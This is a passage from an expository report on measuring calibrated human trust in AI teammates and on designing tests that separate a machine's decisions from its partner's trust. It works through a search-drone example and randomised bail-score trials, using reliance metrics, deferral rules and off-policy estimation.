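Researchers can get round this by recording the person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes. When the machine is right and the person is wrong, the person can switch (correct AI reliance, CAIR) or stay put (incorrect self-reliance, ISR). When the person is right and the machine is wrong, they can stay put (correct self-reliance, CSR) or switch (over-reliance, OR). Two rates follow:

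RAIR = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR)

RSR = CSR / (CSR + OR)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people accept the machine's correction when they need it, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they resist its mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them into an appropriate reliance ratio, RAIR / (1 − RSR). A ratio of 1 means that people switch to right and wrong advice equally often, so they can't tell which is which.

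In an invented example, two searchers each judge whether 100 sectors are empty or occupied, then see the drone's report and judge again. Each searcher's first judgments match the drone's report on 60 sectors, and 56 of those matching judgments are correct. On the other 40 sectors, the drone is right 24 times and the searcher 16 times.

| | Searcher 1 | Searcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the drone is right (of 24) | 18 | 24 |
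| Switches when the drone is wrong (of 16) | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 75% | 75% |
| RAIR | 75% | 100% |
| RSR | 25% | 62.5% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Final accuracy | **78%** | **90%** |

The searchers have the same agreement and switching rates. Searcher 1 switches three times in four, whether the drone is right or wrong, and is less accurate than the drone alone, which is right on 80 sectors. Searcher 2 is 10 points more accurate than the drone.

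RAIR and RSR can still be unfair. If a searcher couldn't tell a good report from a bad one, their best policy would be to follow the drone every time, which gives 80% accuracy but an RSR of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It also distinguishes between the loss caused by following the machine too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

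The searchers in the table can be compared with a perfect judge, who would follow the drone in 24 of the 40 disagreements and reach 96%. Both searchers followed it 30 times, which limits them to at most 90%, so each loses 6 points by following it too often. Searcher 1 loses another 12 points by choosing poorly which reports to follow. Telling Searcher 1 to trust the drone a little less would recover only the 6 points.

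Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so a tester needs to know whether people judge their own performance accurately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures this by having people estimate how many answers they got right, then subtracting the number they actually got right.

### Measuring by task and condition

A single trust rating for a whole system can hide how well people's trust matches each machine's reliability, because one machine's failures can lower trust in the others. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some of the students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the others were always right. Students who had no information about accuracy gave all four drones roughly the same trust rating. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback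 after every response gave ratings that matched the drones' accuracy much better, but this didn't improve their performance.

The machine's side of the comparison needs the same detail. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that people can't tell from 99% accuracy in testing whether the present case is among the 1% the machine gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases.

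A tester who follows Porter and colleagues' advice to measure trust by task and condition should also count right and wrong reliance separately for each task and condition. If most of the drone's wrong reports came from the woods, Searcher 2 might have done well just by learning to doubt it there. The drawback is that each count then covers fewer reports. If sixteen wrong reports are spread evenly over four conditions, each condition has only four, so a single decision moves its RSR by 25 percentage points.

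### Showing confidence

If a machine gives a confidence level with each report, people can accept the high-confidence reports and check the rest. This should help people like Searcher 1, whose trust is about the same for every report. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a promising approach by Okamura and Yamada, who had people look for potholes with a machine's help. In one group, a cue appeared only when someone seemed to be relying on the machine too much or too little. That group outperformed people who saw information about the machine's performance all the time.

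*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites two less encouraging experiments. In one, confidence scores helped people equally whether or not the scores were accurate. In the other, people tended to do better with scores that were too high or too low than with accurate ones. One explanation is that a score can be right on average but wrong for the person reading it. When the drone is 70% sure that someone is in a sector, it may be right 70% of the time across all such sectors. But among those that the searcher has already looked over and thinks empty, the true figure may be 30%. To be useful, a score would also have to be right at each level of the searcher's own confidence.

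"Confidence" can also mean different things. Cancro and colleagues compare two experiments, one in which it meant the machine's past performance and another in which it meant how closely the present case matched the machine's training data. A drone flying in fog for the first time could show high confidence in the first sense and almost none in the second.

Villavicencio and colleagues used medical questions to test how finely to show a language model's uncertainty. For whole answers, the model stated a percentage. For reasoning steps, it scored each claim for or against the answer, and people saw the claims as a diagram. For single words, the shading was based on the probability the model had given each word as it wrote.

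Agreement rose modestly with shaded words, from 67% to 73%, but people didn't become better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. With the diagram of reasoning steps, people searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, and clicked a link to check on 32% instead of 56%. Despite these changes in behavior, Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, including the one that saw no uncertainty.

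The experiment is a fairer test of current displays than of the effect of detail alone, because each level of detail had its own design and its own way of calculating uncertainty. Any of the three could explain the differences. The scores were often overconfident when the answer was wrong because the researchers deliberately didn't select for good ones. More accurate scores might have helped, but a display that discourages checking would be risky until someone has shown that its scores are accurate.

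### Explanations, training and deciding first

A machine can also explain its recommendations. The drone system might show which pixels led it to report a person, or show that it would have reported a sheep if the patch had been smaller. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users must then work out what the explanation implies about the machine's performance, which takes knowledge that many of them lack.

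One survey finds mixed evidence that explanations help people calibrate their trust. In one experiment, visual explanations helped, but in another, explanations of individual predictions had no effect. In a third, explanations helped only when the machine was unreliable. Seeing more of a model's inner workings even made people in one experiment worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

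Training changes expectations before work begins. In an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, also in the survey, people learned what an autonomous vehicle could and couldn't do. Among those who had the less capable vehicle, accidents fell but trust in the vehicle rose. The rise in trust seems odd if training works by correcting over-trust. Perhaps knowing the vehicle's limits made people more willing to use it and also quicker to step in at the right places. An overall trust rating wouldn't show that combination.

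Training can also improve ratings without improving performance. Johnson and colleagues' calibration training kept trust in the simulated pilot steady but didn't help teams overcome its errors, and Shaw's informed students were better calibrated but no more successful. In both cases people learned something about the machine, but it is less clear whether they had a better way to act on what they learned.

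Another method is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. The advice then can't influence their own judgement, and they know to look again if the two disagree. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. Wischnewski and colleagues report that forcing people to assess a system critically improved calibration in an experiment about preparing meals. This gives some support to cognitive forcing in general, although people can assess a system critically without deciding first.

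People who commit to an answer first may also cling to it. The ChatBench participants answered before they saw the AI's response and then gave the AI's evidence less than a third of its full weight, though they may have done so for other reasons. The method also takes time, and a searcher who must study all the footage before reading the drone's report loses much of the benefit of having a drone.

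RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the advice, so results from experiments that use these measures may not hold for a searcher who reads the report before deciding.

### Machines that ask for help

A machine can also help correct trust by estimating its own ability and requesting help when it predicts that it will fail. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. A person and an image classifier labelled 50 pictures together. For each picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type a label. The person then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier so far.

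Each participant worked with two classifiers, both of which labelled 80% of the pictures correctly. The "unaware" classifier used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The "aware" classifier had a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

Both classifiers requested help when their confidence was below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request, and rose by five whenever the person intervened without being asked. In a second round with new participants, a model that used the person's predicted trust replaced the threshold.

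People trusted the aware classifier about 34% more in the first round and 52% more in the second, which the paper reports as an improvement of about 40%. In the first round, team accuracy was 95% with the aware classifier and 90% with the unaware one. On average, people left 2.4 of the aware classifier's roughly ten mistakes uncorrected, compared with 4.8 for the unaware one, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times, compared with 9.4. The uncorrected mistakes account for nearly all the team's errors, so people could evidently label the pictures themselves and mainly needed to know when to step in.

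These are large effects for such a simple change, but they come from 16 engineers and scientists at the company, eight in each round, all of whom had experience with AI. Warmsley and colleagues have applied for a patent on the technology. They present the result as evidence for a closed loop, in which the machine estimates the person's trust and acts on it. But both classifiers adjusted to the person in the same way and differed only in the quality of their self-assessment, so the experiment doesn't show whether estimating trust added anything.

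The task left out most of what makes calibration difficult in a team. Both partners did the same job, their decisions didn't affect the pictures, and people could see after every picture whether the classifier had been right. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees that a machine will assess itself accurately, especially in situations that are new to it.

### Whether higher trust is better trust

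Warmsley and colleagues say that they did not aim merely to inflate trust, and that the increase was a by-product of calibration. Their data show that people relied on the aware classifier more appropriately. Whether their trust was also better calibrated depends on what they were trusting the classifier to do. The two classifiers were equally likely to label correctly, so if people were rating their trust in the labels, at least one of the two ratings was wrong. The aware classifier deserved a higher rating if trust meant expecting it either to be right or to ask for help. The paper doesn't compare the ratings with either standard.

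Warmsley and colleagues also contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing an image classifier's confidence didn't raise trust. People in that experiment based their trust mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the confidence scores were poor, and if so, people were right not to trust the classifier more because of them.

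Raising trust improves calibration only when trust is too low, and makes it worse when trust is already too high. Wischnewski and colleagues found many papers on healthcare aimed at increasing trust regardless of what the system could do, and left these out of their survey. A developer who reports only that trust went up has therefore not shown that calibration improved.

### Whether trust is the right target

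*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. Trust calibration works for *small-world* problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as success. In *large-world* problems, some of these are unknown or still open.

The paper's example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, with fog over both paths and a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. They were right to trust the tool about distance, but distance may not have been what mattered. They could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience, but a measure of trust in the recommendation doesn't account for those options.

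Calibration also needs a fixed standard, but an AI system may change what its user wants. The paper proposes instead that people and machines work out together what they are uncertain about, including which goals to pursue and how to choose between them.

This objection applies most strongly to the executive decisions that worried Porter and colleagues. There is a definite answer to whether a warm patch is a person, but there may not be one, even after the search, to whether the drone system should have searched the gully before the ridge, because that depends on how the team weighs speed against the searcher's safety.

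Defenders of calibration can reply that the paper itself accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and doesn't claim that trust is irrelevant. They can add that large problems contain smaller ones, such as how often the drone misses people, which a team needs to know even while it is still debating its goals. Solving a problem together also takes trust, because the searcher has to believe what the drone system reports.

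They can also make a large-world problem smaller. If the team agrees in advance how many minutes of delay would justify a given risk to the searcher, a tester can score the system's choice of sectors over many simulated searches and compare the score with the searcher's trust. The paper anticipates this kind of reply and objects that decision-theoretic measures work only once the problem has been settled. That is true, but a rescue service has to settle much of it before sending anyone out. Calibration doesn't determine how the service should weigh the risk, and it is no use where people disagree about that.

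### Rules for deciding who decides

Another way round people's miscalibrated trust would be to let software assign each decision to whoever is more likely to get it right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a limit on how well this can work. The ideal rule gives a case to the person when

P(h = y | x) > max f_y(x)

Here x is what the system can observe about the case, h is the person's answer and y is the right answer. The left side is the person's chance of being right, and the right side is the probability the machine gives to its most likely answer.

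The system has to estimate the person's chance of being right from groups of similar cases. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rule minimizes errors only if the groups are fine enough to separate the cases the person should decide from those the machine should. If the searcher is better than the drone in gullies but worse on ridges, a system that groups both as "rocky ground" will assign some cases wrongly. The groups must be finer when the person's skill differs between similar cases, and at the extreme the system would model the person so closely that it might no longer need them.

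The ideal is unattainable when the person knows something that the system can't observe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone is right about a certain kind of sector 80% of the time. The searcher hears a shout in half of these sectors, and is right 95% of the time in those and 55% of the time in the rest. The system can't detect shouts, so it can use only the searcher's average accuracy of 75%, and it assigns every sector to the drone. Assigning the sectors with a shout to the searcher would raise the share of correct decisions from 80% to 87.5%, but the system can't identify those sectors, however much data it has on the variables it can observe.

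The rule may still be worth having because, in the example, it is five points better than leaving everything to the searcher. The theorem rules out matching the ideal, but a search team could accept less than that.

A stronger reply is to let the searcher choose when to rely on the drone. They know whether they heard a shout, and if they also know that the drone is right 80% of the time, they can take over after a shout, leave the rest to the drone and reach the full 87.5%. On this view, the theorem makes calibrated trust more valuable, since a well-calibrated person can do what the automatic rule can't. But the searcher would also need to know how accurate their own judgement is with and without a shout, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically bad at stating their confidence accurately.

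The partners could also combine their answers instead of choosing between them, and then private information does no harm. Some of it is still lost when a searcher reports only "occupied" without saying how sure they are. When both partners see the same evidence, a formula that treats their answers as independent counts that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested such a formula on photographs that 145 people had classified, and the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined result.

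Finally, the searcher can tell the system about the shout. The proof assumes that the system never gets this information, but a few words over the radio may be enough to provide it.

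## Test designs that separate the machine's decisions from its partner's trust

The result of a search depends on the human searcher as well as the drone system, so a team can find the hikers after the system chose sectors badly or fail after it chose well. Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that leaves a necessary task undone. It may have made a bad decision, or it may have predicted that its partner would do the task. The result is the same in both cases, so a tester needs more than the result to judge the machine's decision.

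### Judging a choice without waiting for the result

Testers can score progress during the mission. In American football, the yards gained on a play are a better measure of that play than the final score. Porter and colleagues want similar measures for military missions, preferably on a continuous scale, because a test would have to be very large to detect a link between an early choice and the final outcome.

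For a search, a tester could score each choice of sector by how much it raises the chance of finding the hikers. Suppose the hikers are in the gully with probability 0.4 and on the ridge with probability 0.3, and the drone would spot them 50% of the time in the gully and 90% of the time on the ridge. A flight over the gully adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and a flight over the ridge adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the ridge is the better choice. But if the searcher is about to walk the ridge and would find the hikers there 80% of the time, the drone adds only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 there, and the gully is much better.

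The score therefore requires a forecast of what the searcher will do, which depends on how much the searcher trusts the system. The tester can make the score fairer by using only what the system could have known when it chose, but trust still affects the forecast. A progress score can also reward the wrong behaviour. If it counts hectares covered, for example, a system can score well by flying quickly over bare heath.

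Experts can instead review the reasons for a choice. Porter and colleagues say that evaluators certify people in military tactics this way, because observable criteria alone are not reliable enough. When a student makes a questionable decision, the evaluators ask for an explanation, which is a better guide to how the student will handle other situations. Experienced search leaders could review the drone system's decisions in the same way. They would see its reasons for choosing the gully and the map, battery level and reports it had at the time. They would not be told what happened next, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgement.

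Expert review can mislead because the stated reasons for a choice may not be what produced it. Experts may also share a bad habit and mark down a system that has found a better approach.

Testers can use logs of the machine's internal state to check its reasons. If the designers made the drone system's picture of the situation readable, a tester can compare it with the true situation and with the searcher's picture at the same moment. Porter and colleagues recommend giving more weight in this comparison to the facts that matter most to the decision. A tester might find from the log that the system placed the searcher on the ridge when they were in the woods. Its choice of the gully may then have been a sound executive decision that followed a perceptual mistake.

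Some machines have no internal picture that testers can read, and people can't report everything that influenced them. Testers also can't tell from a log what the system would have chosen if the searcher had acted differently. To find out, they have to restart the system from the logged moment, usually in simulation, with the searcher in a different place.

### Keeping the partner's behaviour the same

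The partner in such a rerun can be a script that follows the same route at the same times whatever the drone system reports. Trust doesn't affect the script's behavior, so if two versions of the system choose different sectors, the difference comes from the systems. Testing the machine's choices requires a scripted partner, whereas Johnson and colleagues scripted the machine in their aircraft experiments, which let them study the people.

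Testing with a scripted partner undervalues a system whose main strength is clear reports, because the script doesn't respond to them. The scripted actions can also stop making sense when the system changes. If a real searcher climbed a ridge because the old version reported a tent there, a partner scripted to repeat that route will climb the ridge even when the new version reports nothing.

A simulated partner can react, and the tester can set its trust directly. In the three linked rules, the tester fixes T at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the human policy determines how the partner acts. If the system chooses the same sectors at all three levels, trust isn't influencing its goals in those scenarios. If the choices differ, the tester can see where and repeat the comparison thousands of times. But the simulation is only as realistic as its model of people, and researchers still don't know, for example,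 how much extra weight people give to failures.

Tests with real people avoid that problem but give up some control. Porter and colleagues recommend a variant of matched pairs, in which the same machine works with different kinds of partners under conditions that are as similar as possible. They complain that military testers usually take whichever operators are available and rarely repeat a test with different ones. If the confident operators fly by day and the cautious ones by night, testers can't tell whether the operators or the darkness caused a difference in results.

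The tester also has to guess which traits matter. Designers might say the machine responds to how assertive its partner seems, but tests might show that it also responds to the partner's height. Trust is even harder to match because it changes during the test, so the tester has to measure it before each mission or change it deliberately, for example with different briefings. The same person also can't search the same hillside twice without remembering where the hikers were.

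### Practice periods and optional use

Practice before a test gives operators' trust time to stabilize. Porter and colleagues recommend a long practice period when people supervise the machine, because complacency takes time to develop and a short test with new operators would probably miss it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) adds that telling people the correct answer after each case can help them judge how accurate their own decisions and the AI's input are.

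Practice doesn't bring everyone to the same level of trust, however. In the earlier constructed example, 36% of people gave up on a good machine within two missions, and longer practice would have raised that share. A tester who starts recording after the practice period will see these people refuse a good machine but won't know why. Practice missions therefore need the same records as the test.

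Test designers also have to decide whether operators may refuse to use the machine. Porter and colleagues note that military tests normally require operators to use the system, so these tests can't show whether they would choose to use it in the field. They recommend combining structured tests with events in which using the system is optional.

The two kinds of event conflict because people who can choose when to use the machine use it where they trust it. Suppose a test has 100 sectors on the heath and 100 in the woods, with one person hidden in each. The drone spots 90% of people on the heath and 50% in the woods. If searchers must use it everywhere, it finds 140 of 200 people, or 70%. If they can choose, and use it in 90 heath sectors and 10 woodland ones, it finds 81 + 5 = 86 of the 100 people in those sectors, or 86%.

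The same drone now appears 16 points better because the searchers kept it out of the woods. The tester also has only ten flights from the woods, where the drone is weak. Requiring the searchers to use the drone spreads the data evenly but hides their good judgement about where to use it.

One compromise is to ask searchers before each sector whether they want to use the drone, then decide at random whether to follow their choice. Their answers show how far they would rely on the drone, and the sectors where they have to use it against their wishes show how it performs where they would have avoided it. If their choice is followed three times in four, they have a reason to answer honestly. But searchers forced to use a drone they distrust may recheck everything it does, so those sectors don't show how it would perform with a willing partner.

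### Randomised advice in a Wisconsin court

Researchers can also randomise who sees a machine's advice, which shows what the advice changes without requiring anyone to follow it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) described the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges' decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A further formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge then either releases the person on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or demands a cash deposit.

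Clerks gave the judge the score in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the score and 705 of the 948 with it. The score seems to have had little overall effect on how strict the judge was.

Those totals hide some changes in the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Counts in the 2024 version of their paper show that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation made the judge more lenient where it was for release and stricter where it was for cash bail, and the two shifts cancelled out.

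Whether the decisions improved is harder to establish. If the judge grants a signature bond, the court eventually learns whether the person commits a new offence. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The original counts for new offences were:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
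| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row shows mistaken releases directly. The other kind of mistake is unneeded cash bail, imposed on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. If s is the share of all arrested people who would not have offended on a signature bond, unneeded cash bail makes up s − 52.4% of cases without the score and s − 53.1% with it. Nobody knows s, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out when we subtract one figure from the other. Unneeded cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points less common with the score.

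Adding the two kinds of mistake gives a reduction of about 1.7 points before rounding. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so chance could easily explain the reduction. Ben-Michael and colleagues also accounted for the arrested people's characteristics, and they too found no significant improvement. Their data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The result fits the wider evidence in Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

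### What the court trial leaves unknown

The trial can't show how often the judge was wrong, with or without the score. The table is consistent with any value of s from about 53% to 78%, so the unnecessary share of cash bail could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

It also can't fully show how the score would have done alone, because the score never decided a case. When the score recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, no one saw what would have happened under a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results for the score alone, which was enough to conclude that it would have imposed more unneeded cash bail than the judge did. The judge was the better choice for anyone who considers unneeded cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

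Imai and colleagues also asked whether the score made the judge stricter with the people whom detention would stop from offending. Randomisation can show only the direction of that effect, and only if we assume that detention never makes anyone more likely to offend. To estimate the effect's size, researchers must know everything relevant that the judge knew, and in Dane County the judge could also hear from lawyers about a person's job or family.

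A later trial in Utah, reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to meeting that requirement. Judges decided 9,855 cases from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, so they can compare people whose files looked alike but who received different decisions. The score also changed more decisions in this trial. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did.

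The court trials assume that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. This assumption is difficult for anyone studying trust, because a judge who has seen a dozen good scores might rely more on the next one. The Wisconsin researchers analysed only each person's first arrest in the study and reported evidence consistent with the assumption. But the judge could still learn across different people's cases, because using first arrests only prevents a person's earlier case from affecting their later one.

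A searcher can discover within the hour that a hiker reported by the drone is actually a tarpaulin, whereas judges may learn slowly whether a release decision was right, since a new offence can come months later. If a tester randomised individual reports, the trust a searcher formed from one report would carry over to the next, including reports in the comparison group. Assigning each searcher to one version of the drone system for a whole series of missions would be safer. This requires more searchers, because a hundred reports to one searcher then count as one partnership rather than a hundred independent trials.

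The risk score also isn't a teammate, since it doesn't respond to the judge. Randomising its advice shows how advice affects a person, but testing how the person's response affects the machine's next goal would require a machine that sets its own goals.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

New trials are expensive, so testers may want to use records of past missions to predict how a new version of the machine would do. They can do this by giving more weight to the logged choices that the new version would make more often. If the old version made choice m_i in situation x_i and the result was r_i, the estimate from n logged choices is

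V = (1/n) × Σ [p_new(m_i | x_i) / p_old(m_i | x_i)] × r_i

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities with which each version makes that choice.

Suppose the old drone system picked the gully 80% of the time and the ridge 20% of the time. Its gully flights succeeded in 50% of cases and its ridge flights in 70%, which averages 54%. A new version would reverse the proportions. Each logged gully flight then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each ridge flight a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The new version's estimated success rate is

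0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.66

The method needs *overlap*, meaning the old version must sometimes have made every choice the new one would make. If the old system had always chosen the gully in this situation, the tester could not learn anything about the ridge by weighting the results. The tester must also know the probabilities and everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues need a condition similar to overlap for who sees the score.

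Changes in trust can make the estimate wrong even when there is overlap. Suppose gusts on the ridge cause false alarms, each of which sends the searcher on a wasted climb. Searchers tolerate this when the old version sends one flight in five to the ridge. When the new version sends four in five there, they stop believing the reports, and success falls to 50% on the ridge and 40% in the gully. The new version's success rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is 6 points worse than the old version's, although the estimate from the logs was a 12-point improvement. The estimate was wrong because the logged results, though accurate, came from searchers whose trust had developed while working with the old version.

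The tester could weight whole missions instead of single choices by multiplying the ratios for every choice in a mission. The estimate would then include the loss of trust caused by many ridge flights in one mission. But the old logs contain hardly any such missions. With ten choices per mission, the new version would pick the ridge every time in about one mission in nine, while the old version would do so in about one in ten million. Reweighting is therefore most reliable for short missions and small changes to the machine, which leave the searcher's experience much the same.

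### Dividing the credit

Suppose the tester has sound results for the person alone, the machine alone and the team. Porter and colleagues suggest that game theory might help to divide the credit, using the *Shapley value*. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. For a team of two, with H, M and HM as the scores of the human, the machine and the team, and a score of zero if nobody searches, the formulas are

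Human's credit = ½ × [H + (HM − M)]

Machine's credit = ½ × [M + (HM − H)]

In a constructed example, the human alone scores 0.50, the machine alone 0.40 and the team 0.64. If the searcher's trust falls and the team's score drops to 0.54, the credits change as follows.

| | Higher trust | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Human's credit | ½ × (0.50 + 0.24) = **0.37** | ½ × (0.50 + 0.14) = **0.32** |
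| Machine's credit | ½ × (0.40 + 0.14) = **0.27** | ½ × (0.40 + 0.04) = **0.22** |

The machine loses nearly a fifth of its credit even though it made the same choices. The formula splits any change in a two-member team's score equally between the members, whoever caused it. If a contract required a credit of at least 0.25, the machine would meet the requirement with one searcher but not with the other.

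When higher trust is treated as a third contributor, the Shapley value understates its effect. The extra 0.10 appears only when the human, the machine and the higher trust are all present, so the Shapley value credits each with a third of it. Trust therefore gets only 0.033, although raising it improved the score by 0.10. This division is fair by the Shapley value's own rules, but a tester who wants to know what trust changed should subtract the score at lower trust (0.54) from the score at higher trust (0.64).

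Psychologists' methods for analysing pairs do more to separate the members, because they use results from many different pairings. A simple version treats the score of machine i with partner j as

score = overall average + machine effect (i) + partner effect (j) + pairing effect (i, j)

The machine effect is how much better or worse than average a machine performs across all its partners. The pairing effect is the remaining difference for a particular pair, and it can be large enough to change which of two machines performs better with a given partner. To distinguish the pairing effect from luck, testers need each pair to complete several missions. If trust grows during those missions, the pairing effect changes while testers are measuring it.

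Sports analysts face a similar problem. In basketball, a player's plus-minus is the number of points by which their team outscores the opposition while they are on court. It can credit a point guard who scores little but makes teammates better, the kind of contribution Porter and colleagues worry that testers will miss. It can also overrate a weak player with excellent teammates. Analysts can correct for this because coaches keep changing the line-up. A drone system that always works with the same searcher provides no such variation. Porter and colleagues add that sports have well-defined intermediate results, which military missions mostly lack.

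### What the US military recommends

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that its teaming models and measures are immature and identifies some specific gaps. Current test strategies rely on single-use cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners, and they don't establish how to measure a team's effectiveness. Testers often can't see a system's status and priorities clearly enough. The guidebook also calls for a more comprehensive evaluation than user opinion surveys.

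It recommends measuring how well each member understands the situation, whether members share information in time, and how well the team fulfils the commander's intent. It also recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue, and adapting the test to the person's role. If a person makes the decisions, the test should focus on whether the interface helps them choose well. If a person supervises, the test should examine whether the system raises the alarm and the person responds. If the machine works alone, the test should establish whether the machine stays reliably within its orders.

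These measures could reveal poor team coordination, but on their own they can't show whether the machine or the searcher's trust caused it. The guidebook warns that the methods assume predictable human responses and stable system behaviour, which may not hold in changing or stressful conditions. A trust feedback loop can violate both assumptions at once.

The department has also worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute since 2023 on a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation.

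### A test plan for the drone system and the searcher

Suppose a rescue service wants to know whether version B of the drone system chooses sectors better than version A. It could first agree on how much delay would justify a given risk to the searcher, then run 24 searchers through the plan below.

| Stage | What stays the same | What varies | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scripted searcher | Searcher's route, hillside, weather | Version A or B | Progress score for each sector choice; experts' ratings of the reasons |
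| 2. Simulated searcher | Hillside, weather, rules for the searcher's behaviour | Version; trust at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 | How far sector choices change with trust |
| 3. Practice | Each searcher's version and briefing | Terrain and light | Trust in each condition; whether the searcher stops using the system |
| 4. Live missions | Each searcher's version and briefing | Terrain and light; required or optional use | Progress, reliance, sector choices and final results |

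The first two stages need few resources and can run thousands of times. For the last two, the service assigns 12 searchers at random to each version. It then randomly picks six of each 12 to hear that the drone spots 70% of people overall, and tells the other six that it spots 90% on the heath and 50% in the woods. (If the versions differ in how well they spot people, each briefing must use the right figures.) Both briefings are true, but the detailed one should produce better-calibrated trust, which the tester can check. Because the briefings are assigned at random, any differences between the groups beyond chance come from the briefing and not from the searchers' personalities.

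Each searcher then completes eight live missions, one for each combination of heath or woods, day or night, and required or optional use of the system. The order differs between searchers so that practice and tiredness don't always favour the same condition. Searchers choose whether to use the system in the optional missions, and in the required ones they first state whether they would have used it. They rate their trust for the coming conditions before every mission, and the system logs its assessment of the situation whenever it chooses a sector.

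The live stage produces 192 missions, too few to compare the versions by how often teams find the missing person. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 64% and 54%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the study would need about 380 missions for each version, and more when the same searchers contribute several each. The comparison will have to rely mostly on the progress scores, with the final results used to check whether teams with higher scores find the person more often.

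Afterwards, the tester restarts the system at a sample of the logged choices and replaces the searcher's position and messages with those of someone who heard the other briefing. If the system then chooses a different sector, the searcher's behaviour has influenced an executive decision. The experts can rate both choices without knowing which searcher's behaviour led to each.

The service can then compare results across the stages. If version B chooses better sectors with the script but its live teams make no more progress, the service should examine the searchers' trust and how the system reports to them before changing how it picks sectors. If B chooses no better with the script but does better with real searchers, its advantage probably lies in its reports or in how it responds to a partner who reacts. If B is better only with searchers who heard the detailed briefing, the service should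 buy that briefing along with the drone.
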